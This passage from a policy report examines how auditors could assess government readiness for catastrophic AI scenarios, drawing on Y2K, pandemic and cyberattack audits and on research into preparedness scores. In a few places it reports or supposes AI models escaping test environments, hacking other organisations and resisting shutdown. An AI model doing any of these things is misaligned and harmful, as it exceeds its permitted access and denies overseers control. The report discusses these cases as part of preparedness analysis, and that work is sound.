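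GAO ended its explainer with questions for policymakers, including how to monitor AI agents, and did not judge any agency's work. Parts of the explainer are already out of date, such as its reference to a study in which the best agent completed only about 30% of software tasks by itself.

### What Congress has asked for

The broadest request came early, in June 2023, when Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Senator Gary Peters wrote to GAO to ask for a technology assessment of the harms of generative AI (Markey, 2023). Their 13 questions ranged from training data to the treatment of workers who label it. In the last, they asked what was known about the dangers of more powerful AI, from injuries and deaths "up to human extinction", and how to address them. They also mentioned chemical and biological weapons.

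GAO's *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025) followed 22 months later. It covered energy and water use and five risks to people and society, including unsafe systems that could help someone cause harm. GAO said it was difficult to make definitive statements about these risks because the technology was changing quickly and developers did not disclose some key technical information. Its options for addressing the human effects were to keep current policies, encourage use of existing AI frameworks, or share best practices and set standards.

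GAO's published summary mentions national security but not human extinction or loss of control. The senators' last question was very difficult to answer with the available evidence, so GAO may have been wise to concentrate on more measurable effects. Senator Markey welcomed the findings about AI's harm to the climate and communities in his office's *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts*.

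Later requests were narrower. Welch and Wyden (2024), in *Letter from Senators Welch and Wyden to GAO on AI Export Controls*, asked how far American export controls cover AI and whether agencies assess how well the controls work. In February 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) asked for a review of federal and state laws that apply to AI. This could help a future auditor find criteria to audit against, but the committee did not ask whether anyone was prepared for an emergency.

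The covert tests also began with a request. Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to investigate the malicious use of AI. She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI risks, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

Members of Congress who worry about loss of control of AI have mostly written to people other than government auditors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks urged the Trump administration in June 2026 to consider the risk that AI could learn to improve itself without human help. According to MeriTalk, nineteen House members asked the Speaker for hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic after models from both companies escaped from their test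 environments and hacked other organisations.

In August a group of senators wrote to the administration about Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) argues that a rigorous and predictable process needs a basis in law. Such a law would also let auditors check whether agencies had carried out the reviews that Congress required.

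None of these three letters asked GAO for an audit. GAO could start one anyway, as it did with the infrastructure assessments.

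## Audits of readiness for Y2K, pandemics and cyberattacks

American and British auditors have examined preparedness for severe events including the Y2K bug, pandemics and cyberattacks on government, but no auditor appears to have examined preparedness for catastrophic AI scenarios.

### The year 2000

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might behave as if it were 1900. A program that calculated ages or interest could then give wrong answers or stop working. Officials feared that the fault, known as Y2K, would delay payments, ground flights and cut off power.

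The US government was slow to start preparing for Y2K. A House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on the problem in April 1996. In February 1997 GAO added it to its High-Risk List of federal problems that most need attention, according to its retrospective report *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). From May 1997 OMB required the major departments and agencies to report their progress every quarter.

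GAO also told agencies how to do the work. It published four guides, roughly in the order agencies would need them.

| Guide | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing and organising the whole effort | February 1997 | September 1997 |
| Keeping services going if systems fail | March 1998 | August 1998 |
| Testing repaired systems | June 1998 | November 1998 |
| Planning for the days around the date change | None listed | October 1999 |

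The guides made later audits easier. OMB and the council of federal chief information officers adopted the contingency planning guide for the whole government, so auditors who asked for a contingency plan could cite the guide as well as good practice. Agencies also used the same terms and gathered data in similar ways, so auditors could compare agencies more easily.

Over the next few years GAO issued more than 160 reports and testimony statements on Y2K, some about single agencies and others about the whole government. Congress held over 100 hearings in four years. The House subcommittee that had held the first hearing also graded agencies on public report cards, and the Department of Energy later said that such visible measures had caught its senior managers' attention.

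Agencies acted on some Y2K recommendations within months. In April 1998 GAO urged the two-month-old President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion to organise its work by economic sector. The council set up more than 25 sector groups, which worked with over 250 organisations. GAO also asked for a plan to find and keep technical staff. By October the federal personnel office had let agencies rehire retired civil servants for Y2K work without the usual cut in pay. Agencies have been much slower to act on GAO's recommendations about AI inventories.

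Companies held much of the information the government needed, but they feared lawsuits if they said anything wrong about their products. Some also worried that cooperating with competitors would break antitrust law. In October 1998 Congress gave companies limited legal protection for sharing Y2K information. The President's Council credited the law with increasing disclosures, and some large telecommunications companies offered to share what they knew with smaller ones.

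OMB reported that 21% of the major agencies' most important systems were ready in May 1997, and 99.9% in December 1999. But a system can pass its own test and still fail when it exchanges data with another. End-to-end tests check for this by following a transaction, such as a benefit payment, through all the systems that handle it. On 4 November 1999, eight weeks before the date change, GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) warned that repairs, end-to-end tests and contingency plans were still unfinished at every level of government and in key industries.

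### Why a quiet New Year proves little

Few Y2K failures harmed the public, according to GAO's January 2000 testimony, *Leadership and Partnerships Result in Limited Rollover Disruptions*, but some were serious enough to need a contingency plan. The Defense Department could not process data from one of its satellite-based intelligence systems until 3 January, and used backup procedures for its most urgent needs. A system that warns of dangerous winds near the ground failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have affected flights if the weather had been severe. Some welfare clients in Oregon received their payments a day late. A Louisiana system for checking Medicaid eligibility stopped for about ten hours on 29 February because it did not recognise the leap day.

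Such a mild outcome could mean that the repairs prevented serious disruption, or that the fault would never have caused much. Suppose that in 1999 someone thought these equally likely. They expected a 90% chance of a quiet New Year if the danger was real, because of all the repairs, and a 99% chance if it was not. After the quiet New Year, their probability that the danger had been real would fall only from 50% to about 48%.

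Systems that nobody repaired are more informative. By mid-February 2000, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 from 872 senders. GAO reported that officials traced most of these claims to health care providers that had not upgraded their systems. The fault was real, and skipping the upgrade had consequences. But Medicare could simply return the claims, so we can learn little from them about what would have happened at an unrepaired power station. A better test would compare many similar organisations, including some that had spent heavily on repairs and some that had done almost nothing.

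Even if the repairs prevented a disaster, it is hard to say how much the auditors contributed, because Congress, OMB, the President's Council and GAO were pressing the same agencies at the same time. GAO based its account of the lessons on discussions with 22 people it brought together from government and industry, formal lessons from nine of the 24 major agencies, and reports by bodies that had helped lead the work. It did not assess whether the agencies' lessons were valid, and many of the people it consulted had good reason to believe their own efforts had mattered. In its comments on GAO's draft, OMB gave the most credit to the technicians who repaired and tested the systems.

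The specific changes that followed the auditors' advice, such as the government-wide use of their contingency guide, are stronger evidence of the audits' value. They show that the audits influenced how agencies prepared, but not how much worse January 2000 would have been without them.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Unlike Y2K, COVID-19 did not arrive on a date known in advance. The National Audit Office's *Initial learning from the government's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* drew on 17 reports the office had already published on the response. In November 2021, the office's report *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* examined how central government had prepared before the virus arrived.

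The UK had looked well prepared on paper. It had assessed national risks since 2005, and in 2019 Parliament's science office noted that others regarded the country as a leader in this work. From 2008 the public version of the assessment, the National Risk Register, ranked pandemic influenza as the top risk other than deliberate attacks. All 38 local emergency planning groups in England listed pandemic influenza on their own registers.

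The government had planned for two kinds of outbreak. The 2017 register gave these possible consequences:

| | Influenza pandemic | Emerging infectious disease, such as Ebola |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms | Up to half the population | Several thousand |
| Deaths | 20,000 to 750,000 | Up to 100 |

COVID-19 fitted neither plan. It killed a smaller share of those it infected than Ebola did, but people without symptoms spread it widely. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates emergency planning, told the National Audit Office that scientists had considered a disease of this kind less likely than the other two. Many other countries had also prepared for influenza.

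Some of the preparation was still useful. Hospitals could use protective equipment from the existing stockpile, and a draft law on pandemic influenza became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. Officials had written that draft after Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 pandemic simulation.

The way the government assessed risks probably made the gap harder to see. For each risk, officials described a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" within the next two years. This gives planners something definite to plan for, but it also means that many organisations prepare for the same event and neglect its variations. Academics and the government's own scientific advisers were among those who had suggested improvements, including using more than one scenario and paying more attention to risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. Those risks would include most catastrophic AI scenarios.

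Officials had also thought more about illness than about its wider effects. In their 2019 assessment, they recognised that an influenza-type pandemic could disrupt schools, food supplies and transport. Yet the government had no detailed plans for supporting jobs, managing disrupted schooling or shielding the most vulnerable people by keeping them at home. By July 2021 the estimated lifetime cost of its response was £370 billion.

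The plans also had weaknesses unrelated to the choice of disease. In February and March 2020 a government working group reviewed the existing pandemic plans and rated 82% of them unable to meet the demands of a real incident. Only nine of 76 plans had mostly or fully considered what to do if suppliers or delivery partners failed. Winter Willow, a large exercise in 2007, had already shown that organisations needed to coordinate their plans with those of their partners, but the National Audit Office found little evidence of such coordination in most of the plans it reviewed.

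Nobody had the job of checking that departments' emergency plans would work. The Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had no remit to give formal assurance of other departments' plans, although its officials said they put pressure on departments that handled risks badly. Preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union also occupied 56 of the unit's 94 staff. That work improved some departments' ability to handle a crisis, but the government paused other emergency planning to do it.

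Although an auditor in 2019 could hardly have predicted a coronavirus, they could have read the plans, asked what would happen if a supplier failed, and checked whether departments had followed the advice from the 2007 exercise. None of these checks requires knowing which disease will come next. According to BBC News' *Covid*, the government replied that the unprecedented pandemic had challenged health systems around the world. That fairly answers the criticism that it had planned for influenza, but it is a weak defence for ignoring a warning that was 13 years old.

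The National Audit Office also saw no evidence that the government had agreed how much pandemic risk it was willing to accept, a gap that would have concerned an auditor at any time. An auditor cannot easily say there are too few hospital beds unless ministers have decided how bad an outbreak hospitals should be able to handle. The auditors asked the Cabinet Office to settle and publicise how much risk the government would accept from emergencies that affect the whole country, and to establish who leads on them.

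### An audit before the next pandemic

The UK has since created a new health security agency, written new resilience strategies and held more exercises. According to the National Audit Office's *Preparedness for early stages of future pandemics*, there has been little independent assessment of whether these reforms work in practice. The office plans to examine whether clear arrangements exist, whether they give the government real operational capability, and whether they support good decisions and limit the damage. The office's *Cross-government* list of work schedules the study for spring 2027.

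The study could be a useful model for AI because auditors will have to judge a plan before the emergency it is meant for. They can fairly easily check whether an arrangement exists, but to judge whether an agency could carry it out, they will need other evidence, such as what staff did in an exercise and how long it took.

The National Audit Office has already audited preparedness for another rare event, severe space weather, in which solar storms can damage satellites and power grids. It found that the government had improved the country's resilience but still had problems to resolve. Auditors can therefore assess readiness for a disaster before it happens, although nobody will know how accurate this assessment was until a severe storm arrives.

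### Cyberattacks on the British government

Cyberattacks give auditors many more real failures to study. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre managed 430 potentially severe incidents in the year to August 2024 and judged 89 of them nationally significant. In June 2024, an attack on a company that ran blood and tissue tests for hospitals in south-east London led two hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. The National Audit Office reports both sets of figures in *Government cyber resilience* (2025), an audit of whether departments could keep their main services running and protect their data during an attack.

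Until 2023 the government relied on departments to assess themselves. On that basis it estimated that 25% of government organisations met its minimum standards in 2022, but the data were limited and subjective. In April 2023 the Cabinet Office's security group introduced a four-step scheme called GovAssure.

First, the group and the department agree what level of protection the department needs, given its work, its computer systems, how likely attackers are to target it and how much risk it will accept. The department then assesses its most important systems against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre. Independent reviewers check the department's answers. Finally, the group and the department agree a plan to fix the most urgent problems.

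In the first year, 35 departments and other bodies assessed 72 systems, and the reviewers checked 58 of them. They found serious weaknesses in basic controls, including keeping track of equipment and software, watching for attacks and planning how to respond to them. The security group told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

The National Audit Office assessed the 58 systems using the results of the government's own scheme, rather than trying to break into the systems itself. This let a small audit team cover far more than it could have tested, but the audit shared the scheme's limits. Departments had chosen which systems counted as critical, and the audit did not cover systems classified secret or above.

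The scheme also left out old systems, because many of its recommended controls would not suit them. Departments reported at least 228 such systems in March 2024. Old systems are often easier to attack, since their makers may no longer fix known flaws and few people know how to maintain them. Departments had rated 63 of the 228 as high for both the likelihood and the impact of operational and security problems, but these ratings were not detailed. Departments had no fully funded plans to fix 120 of the systems. The results for the 58 reviewed systems may therefore give too favourable a picture of government systems as a whole.

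In its 2022 strategy, the government aimed to have its critical functions "significantly hardened" against cyberattack by 2025 and the whole public sector resilient to known kinds of attack by 2030. The National Audit Office concluded in January 2025 that improvement had been too slow to meet the 2025 target. Trendall (2025), in *Government must address cyber security staffing shortage, NAO warns*, reported that the auditors expected regular incidents with a significant impact on public services.

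Staffing was a large part of the problem. In 2023-24, one in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, and 70% of the specialist security architects were temporary. Departments blamed government pay and slow recruitment. Some had also cut their security programmes sharply since January 2023 to pay for other priorities.

The centre of government had no good way to tell whether departments were improving. By January 2025 the security group had not given departments a shared plan for carrying out the strategy or built a full system for measuring progress. It had agreed improvement plans with departments by August 2024, but three months later it had not asked about their progress because it wanted to give them more time. Some departments also did not understand how far the security group or the National Cyber Security Centre was responsible for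 handling incidents.

AI was a minor part of the audit. The National Audit Office noted that AI could help both attackers and defenders. The GovAssure reviews ended in July 2024, well before AI models broke into AISI's test networks. The faults the reviewers found would matter against any attacker, but a slow response plan is a bigger problem if AI agents can move through a network faster than people can.

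### Better risk management on paper

These failures raise the question of whether government bodies use what they know about risk when they make decisions. The National Audit Office's *Risk management in government*, published on 18 November 2026, covers central government bodies' skills and systems for managing risk, their leadership and culture, and how far risk affects their decisions. The risks covered range from fraud and late projects to pandemics, cyber incidents and national security emergencies.

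The auditors concluded that many bodies had strengthened their arrangements in recent years, but mostly by improving tools, frameworks and processes. The bodies varied widely in whether they used risk information to make decisions, how they managed risks that cross organisational boundaries, and how they responded to new threats. Michael Power has made a similar complaint about audit, but here the auditors themselves say that paperwork is not enough.

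Some of these problems date back to at least 2004, when only a quarter of the departments surveyed for the National Audit Office's *Managing risks to improve public services* were confident that they had an overall view of their exposure to risk. Where several organisations delivered a service together, it was sometimes unclear which of them was responsible for which risk. The two reports used different surveys and methods, so they can't show how much changed in the 22 years between them. But both found weaknesses in how shared risks were managed, and a serious AI incident would almost certainly involve several departments and at least one company.

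The risk management audit did not assess whether government spending on managing risk was good value overall. Assessing this would be very difficult for rare disasters because, as with Y2K, the benefit is mostly harm that never happens.

### What made Y2K easier to audit

Y2K had a known deadline, an agreed list of fixes, systems that people could test, and somebody responsible for the result, all of which helped auditors track readiness. The other cases have fewer of these features. The entries in this table are judgements, and the last column covers three rather different scenarios.

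| | Y2K | Pandemics | Cyberattacks on government | Catastrophic AI scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known deadline | Yes | No | No, only targets | No |
| Agreed list of fixes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Mostly for AI-run cyberattacks, partly for biological misuse, hardly at all for loss of control |
| Testable systems | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Responsible owner | Yes | For health effects, but not for the whole emergency | On paper | Unclear, especially for loss of control |

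Nobody could postpone the Y2K deadline of 1 January 2000, so auditors could work backwards from it and warn in November that agencies were running out of time. The British government set its own 2025 target for cyber security and was on course to miss it, but there would be no single moment when everyone saw the result. Other priorities can also displace a target set by ministers, as they displaced security programmes in some departments.

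Catastrophic AI scenarios have no fixed date. Forecasts are a poor substitute, since officials who had planned for an AI model to solve AISI's Zero Energy test in 2027 would have been unprepared when a model solved it in 2026. A government could instead tie its deadlines to test results, for example by requiring hospitals to rehearse working without their main network within 60 days of a model passing a certain test. An auditor could check whether they did. But the warning might come too late, because attackers could already have access to that model or a similar one.

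Y2K repair was an enormous job with a clear goal. Programmers had to find the two-digit dates, correct them and test the result.

Many of the precautions against AI-run cyberattacks are ones that departments should already be taking against human attackers, such as stronger passwords, a second login check, offline backups and a rehearsed response plan. An auditor could start with the existing cyber framework and adjust it for whatever AI changes, such as how quickly staff must react.

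If somebody used AI to design a biological weapon, hospitals would need much of what they need in a natural pandemic, including protective equipment, spare capacity and reliable suppliers. Auditors could check all of these without knowing anything about AI. Preventing the attack is a separate task, much of which would fall to AI companies, laboratories and the police. COVID-19 also showed the risk of planning for only one kind of outbreak, and an attacker might choose or create a disease that the plan does not cover.

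There is no similar list for loss of control of an AI system. Some precautions make sense in almost any such scenario, such as knowing whom to call at each AI company and being able to disconnect essential services from the internet. But experts would disagree about whether these precautions would be nearly sufficient or almost useless against a highly capable system resisting shutdown. An auditor could report which precautions the government has in place, but could not honestly express the result as a percentage like the 99.9% for Y2K.

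Engineers could test for Y2K faults by setting a computer's clock forward to the year 2000 and watching what happened. Once they had repaired a program properly, it stayed repaired, because the problem did not change. Cyberattackers keep finding new methods, so a security review from 2024 becomes less useful over time. The same is true of defences against AI, and models have been improving quickly.

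Auditors could still test much of the government's side. They could watch a hospital run for a day without its network, or measure how long officials take to reach an AI company at night. End-to-end tests, like those used for Y2K, could also find problems that testing each department separately would miss. If the payment network failed, for example, one department might be able to print emergency vouchers and another might have a list of the people who need them, but the departments might be unable to combine the two.

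Nobody can safely stage the escape of a dangerous AI system to see whether the authorities could stop it. Officials can rehearse the decisions they would face, but the exercise will depend on the organisers' guesses about how the system would behave. If the organisers underestimate the system, the authorities could do well in the exercise and still fail in a real escape. Winter Willow showed that even a good exercise achieves little if nobody acts on the results.

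The President made agency heads responsible for preparing their own systems for Y2K and put the chair of his Y2K council in charge of overseeing the effort. OMB named a lead agency for each of 43 important programmes, such as food stamps and Medicare, so Congress knew whom to summon if a programme fell behind.

Responsibility was less clear in the other two cases. Before COVID-19, the British health department planned for the effects on health and social care, but the National Audit Office afterwards asked who should lead in an emergency that affected everything at once. In cyber security, departments were responsible for their own systems, but some were confused about who did what at the centre of government.

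AI would add private companies to this arrangement. If a model escaped from a company's test environment and began breaking into hospital networks, the company would know most about the model, the cyber agency would know most about the attack, and the health department would have to keep patients safe. Even if each were well prepared for its part, there might be nobody with the authority to order a shutdown or decide which hospitals to help first. An auditor could begin by asking each department who would make those decisions, and would have a finding to report if two departments named each other.

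## Whether readiness scores predict performance in a crisis

A legislature might want a single score for how well prepared its country is. COVID-19 is the best test so far of whether such scores predict performance in a crisis, because researchers had scored many countries before the pandemic and the virus then reached nearly all of them.

### Two ways to score a country

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, created it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The first edition appeared on 24 October 2019, about two months before China reported the first cases of COVID-19. The average score was 40.2, and no country was fully prepared, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security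 Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019).

For that edition, researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each country and grouped the answers into six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which covers general conditions such as infrastructure and government effectiveness. The overall score is a weighted average of the six. Because the answers came from public information, a country can lose points if it has a good plan but hasn't published it. Presumably it can also gain points by publishing a plan that nobody could carry out.

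The World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is closer to an audit. A country volunteers for it, and outside experts help to assess 19 technical areas. The WHO designed it to help countries measure their own progress, not to rank them, but researchers have averaged the 19 areas to compare countries. The two schemes mostly agree. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.82 between them, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

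### The United States came first

The United States topped the 2019 GHS Index with a score of 83.5, ahead of the United Kingdom at 77.9, and scored 98.2 for early detection. GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* (2020), a statement published that April, tried to correct "misconceptions" about the American score. The United States later reported more cases and deaths than any other country.

Comparing totals is unfair to large countries, but the index also did badly in early per-person comparisons. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 mostly rich countries on their cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand came first, although the index had placed it joint 35th in the world overall and 107th for early detection.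 The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so countries with better index scores tended to do worse.

This ranking was crude. New Zealand's recovery rate came out at 124%, which is impossible, and the United Kingdom's at less than 1%, which probably reflects record-keeping more than patients' outcomes. Countries that the virus reached late also looked more successful in May 2020 than they might have a year later.

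Haider and colleagues compared the scores with deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Higher scores correlated with more deaths on both the GHS Index (0.31) and the JEE (0.37). But neither score had a significant effect once they adjusted for the share of the population aged 65 or over. Each extra percentage point in that share was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

Many other researchers found the same perverse pattern. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at deaths. Seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three found fewer and three found no clear relation. (One study is counted in two groups because its result changed over time.) *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the relation reversed during the pandemic among the larger EU countries and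 the United Kingdom. The correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021, so a study's result could depend on the month in which the researcher downloaded the data.

### Why age and missing deaths change the answer

COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. These countries also tend to be better at counting deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, while countries in sub-Saharan Africa reported about 9%.

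Suppose two countries have 10 million people each. Country A has a high preparedness score and an old population, and country B has a low score and a young one. In a third country, the reference country, COVID-19 killed 1% of people aged 65 or over and 0.05% of everyone else. All the figures are invented.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness score | High | Low |
| People aged 65 or over | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
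| Reported deaths | 13,500 | 1,320 |
| Share of deaths reported | 75% | 10% |
| Actual deaths | 18,000 | 13,200 |
| Deaths at the reference country's rates | 24,000 | 8,800 |
| Actual deaths ÷ deaths at reference rates | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Country A did ten times worse than country B on reported deaths. Including unreported deaths cuts the difference to about 36%, and adjusting for age reverses it. Country A had a quarter fewer deaths than a population of its age would have had at the reference country's rates, while country B had one and a half times as many as expected on the same basis.

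Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used a ratio like the one in the last row, with the United States as the reference country:

death ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over all age groups of (reference death rate × number of people)

Excess deaths are those above the number a country would normally have had. In countries without good records, researchers have to estimate them with a statistical model, and the result can depend on which model they use. If country B had really reported 30% of its deaths, it would have had 4,400 deaths and a ratio of 0.5, which is better than country A's.

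### The later studies disagree

The 2023 study covered 183 countries. Before the adjustment for age, the index had a weak positive correlation of 0.11 with excess death rates, which could easily have been chance. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess death rates. This correlation is moderate, with the score accounting for about 15% of the variation between countries.

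Rich countries score higher and also have more money to spend in an emergency, so the researchers then adjusted for national income. Each five extra points on the index was still associated with a death ratio 0.21 lower. Two countries 20 points apart would differ by about 0.8, a large gap given the world average of 1.79.

One reason for caution is that the result depends on estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. When the researchers used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist* instead, the relation disappeared. For countries with scores below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's, about the same difference as in the example of country B. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that the other two sources may rely too heavily on reported deaths. A study in Zambia that found ten times as many deaths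 as the official count makes this plausible, but it does not prove that IHME's figures are right. Another reason for caution is that several of the researchers worked at NTI or Brown University's Pandemic Center, which now help to run the index.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, also used IHME's data, for 177 countries, but reached a different conclusion. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died. They also adjusted for many more conditions, including air pollution, body weight and the share of the population living near sea level. Neither the GHS Index nor the JEE had a meaningful relation with either outcome. Splitting the outcome in two may explain part of the disagreement, because small advantages in infection and fatality rates could add up to a clearer advantage in total deaths.

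*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of missing deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records and index scores. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But this relation mostly disappeared among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. Smaller groups make any relation harder to detect, and few poor countries had good enough records to be included. Still, the result suggests that the index partly measures how rich and well run a country is.

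The separate parts of the index show the same pattern. The table gives some of their correlations with the death ratio in the 2023 study, adjusted for age but not yet for income.

| Part of the index | Correlation with death ratio |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Adequate infrastructure | −0.52 |
| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
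| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

The last two are too weak to rule out chance. General government effectiveness was the strongest predictor of deaths, and the measures closest to an emergency planner's work had the weakest relation with them. The risk environment category, which includes government effectiveness, was also the only one of the six still associated with fewer deaths when the researchers used the other two sets of estimates.

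The perverse early results therefore came mostly from unfair comparisons. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, reached much the same view and attributed the results to older populations, earlier outbreaks and misclassified deaths. But there is still only weak evidence that a higher score protects a country beyond the benefits of being rich and well governed.

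A score can be useful even if it doesn't predict deaths. Ledesma and colleagues describe the index as an inventory of a country's resources and plans. A health minister can use such an inventory to identify gaps. In the July 2026 edition for Africa, for example, biosecurity and biosafety remained "critically low", according to the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026).

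### What the scores leave out

The GHS Index does not cover political leadership, which Prasiska and colleagues consider one of its main gaps. They contrast the conflicting advice that Americans heard from President Trump and public health experts with the clear communication in South Korea and New Zealand. American states also followed different strategies, and early rules delayed the use of testing equipment, even though the United States had the world's best score for detection.

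Public trust is another gap. The index includes public confidence in government only as one small item among many, so it has little effect on the total. Bollyky and colleagues found that infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and, especially, each other. If trust was the cause, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide. For trust in government, the figure was about 13%. It is far from certain that trust was the cause, because countries where people distrust each other also tend to have more corruption and inequality.

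Averages can also hide a serious weakness, as they could in the Norwegian auditors' ratings of AI systems. The United States came first overall despite scoring 33.5 for access to healthcare, well below the world average of 55.2, according to GHS Index's *United States of America* (2021). Someone who puts off seeing a doctor because of the cost may spread a virus for days before a laboratory detects it.

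### What exercises add

An exercise tests whether people can do what the plan expects of them. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, a review of public evidence on health emergencies in the European Union and neighbouring countries, separates arrangements on paper from arrangements that someone has tested. The reviewers collected 21 pieces of evidence on exercises and learning from 15 sources. Ten described a policy, 13 described an established mechanism, seven came from completed exercises, and one came from a real event. Some pieces counted in more than one group.

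Reports on completed exercises were the clearest direct evidence. In March 2026, for instance, Belgium used an imaginary Ebola outbreak to test how officials would spot imported cases, share information and warn the public. But only about half of the first 15 countries assessed under an EU scheme held exercises regularly.

Researchers know little about how reliably exercises reveal weaknesses. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review, found 15 relevant articles, ten of which described a single exercise and its evaluation. One exercise can expose a fault, such as an out-of-date phone list, but it cannot show how many faults the organisers missed. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* concludes that nobody knows whether the usual methods of assessing exercises are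 effective.

Performance in an exercise is a fair substitute for performance in an emergency only if the scenario resembles what could really happen, according to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*. The paper reviews 90 reports on American responses to the H1N1 flu pandemic and three hurricanes to find recurring problems that organisers could build into their scenarios. Organisers of an exercise on loss of control of an AI system would have no such collection of reports.

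The weak result for exercises in the table above does not show that exercises are useless. The index relies on public information, which is more likely to show that a country held an exercise than how badly it went or whether anyone fixed the problems it exposed.

### A score for AI preparedness

Any score for preparedness for AI harm will have the same problems. It would be easy to compile one from a list of strategies, budgets and named officials, but the score might mostly reflect which countries are rich and well governed. To find out whether it measures more than that, researchers would have to compare scores set before an emergency with what happened during it. For an AI-run cyberattack, they could measure how long officials took to notice the attack, how long hospitals or payment systems were down, and how many people were harmed.

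They would also need to compare countries fairly. A country that runs everything online has more to lose from a cyberattack, just as a country with an older population was more vulnerable to COVID-19. A fair measure would compare the damage in one country with what others would have suffered from a similar attack on similarly exposed systems. A country that monitors its networks well will also report more incidents than one that doesn't, so a low count, like those in the European parallel audit, would be a poor reason for a high score.

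No catastrophic AI scenario has happened, so there are no outcomes to compare with the scores. Even if an AI score predicted outcomes as well as the GHS Index appeared to in the most favourable study, with a correlation of −0.39, researchers would need about 50 comparable cases for an 80% chance of detecting the relation. Researchers still disagree about whether the GHS Index predicted performance in COVID-19, even though more than 170 countries faced the same virus at roughly the same time. Comparable cases may be harder to find for AI, because one emergency might hit a single country or company and the next might involve a very different model.

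Parts of a score could be tested sooner on smaller events. If auditors scored 50 hospitals on their readiness to work without computers, and each hospital then spent a day with its network switched off, researchers could see whether those with higher scores treated more patients safely. They could also check whether organisations with higher scores recover faster from ordinary cyberattacks. Neither test would show whether a government could regain control of an AI system that was resisting shutdown, so any points awarded for that would depend on expert judgement.

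## Legal powers, secrecy and independence

To find out how officials would handle an AI emergency, an auditor needs documents and answers from people who may not want to give them. The law requires government departments to cooperate with their national auditor, but it requires much less of intelligence agencies and AI companies.

### What GAO can demand

GAO has a broad right to federal records. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, the Comptroller General may obtain whatever agency records GAO needs for its audits, evaluations and investigations. Suppose GAO asks a department for its log of AI incidents and the department stalls. GAO can then take three steps:

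1. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the department, giving the legal authority and the reason for the request. The head has 20 days to reply and must describe any record the department is withholding and explain why.
2. If GAO still has not seen the log, the Comptroller General may report this to Congress, the President, the Attorney General, the director of OMB and the head of the department.
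3. After another 20 days, GAO may sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court can punish anyone who disobeys its order.

GAO must therefore wait at least 40 days after its formal letter before it can sue, and the case could take much longer. The report to Congress is probably the more useful threat, because Congress controls the department's budget.

In GAO's best-known lawsuit for records, it sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for those of an energy policy task force. A federal judge dismissed the case because the Comptroller General had not suffered the kind of personal injury required to sue, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress amended the law to confirm that GAO may go to court for records. The amendment may not be enough, because the injury requirement comes from the Constitution.

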